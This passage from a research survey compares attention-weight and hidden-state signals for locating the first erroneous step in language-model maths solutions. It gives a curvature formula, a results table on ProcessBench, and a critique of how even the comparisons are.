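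Attention weights allow a more specific intervention than hidden-state projections do. A researcher could raise the weight on a number the model seems not to have used and see whether the error disappears, then do the same for an irrelevant number of similar length. The Lookback Lens experiment doesn't test this, because it selects among pieces of text that have already been generated, without changing the attention weights.

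### Both signals on the same solutions

Few studies compare attention and hidden-state signals on the same reasoning. In tests by Masoomi and colleagues, LLM-Check's attention score mostly did worse than its hidden-state score, but neither was designed to find the step that went wrong.

Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, address that more directly. They used ProcessBench solutions by seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and asked whether attention improves classifiers that already have other internal signals. For a link of strength a from one token to an earlier one, let w = −log a, so that weak links have a large w. The curvature of the link is

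F = 2 − √w × Σ 1/√w′

where the sum covers all links into the later token and out of the earlier one. A weak link between strong ones has a low curvature, which might indicate a bottleneck in the flow of information.

The score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions in which the classifier flags no step and the share of wrong solutions in which the first step it flags is the first error. The "simple statistics" are the entropy of the attention weights, their concentration and the weight on the first token, so they also test whether an attention sink explains the gain.

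| Classifier's original input | Original | With simple statistics | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noël's spectral measures | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.347 |
| Last token of the step, linear classifier | 0.183 | 0.185 | 0.191 |
| Last token of the step, small network | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.304 |
| All tokens of the step (ReProbe) | 0.293 | 0.310 | 0.347 |

(The last three rows use hidden states from the last layer.)

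ReProbe gains the most, with a higher score in 18 of 22 combinations of model and problem set. The simple statistics give less than a third of that gain, so attention sinks alone probably don't explain ReProbe's gain. For the small network, the gain is indistinguishable from chance. Even the best scores are low, about what a classifier would get if it succeeded on 35% of correct solutions and 35% of wrong ones.

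The gain for ReProbe suggests that attention adds information beyond the hidden states, but the comparison isn't quite even because curvature comes from every layer and the hidden states come only from the last. Hidden states from the other layers might have helped just as much. Curvature also depends on length, since if all links were equally strong, it would be 2 minus the number of neighbouring links, and that number grows with the text. Neither the simple statistics nor a second control based on the weights themselves counts these links. A fairer test would give ReProbe the hidden states of all layers, the position of the step and the number of tokens so far before adding curvature.
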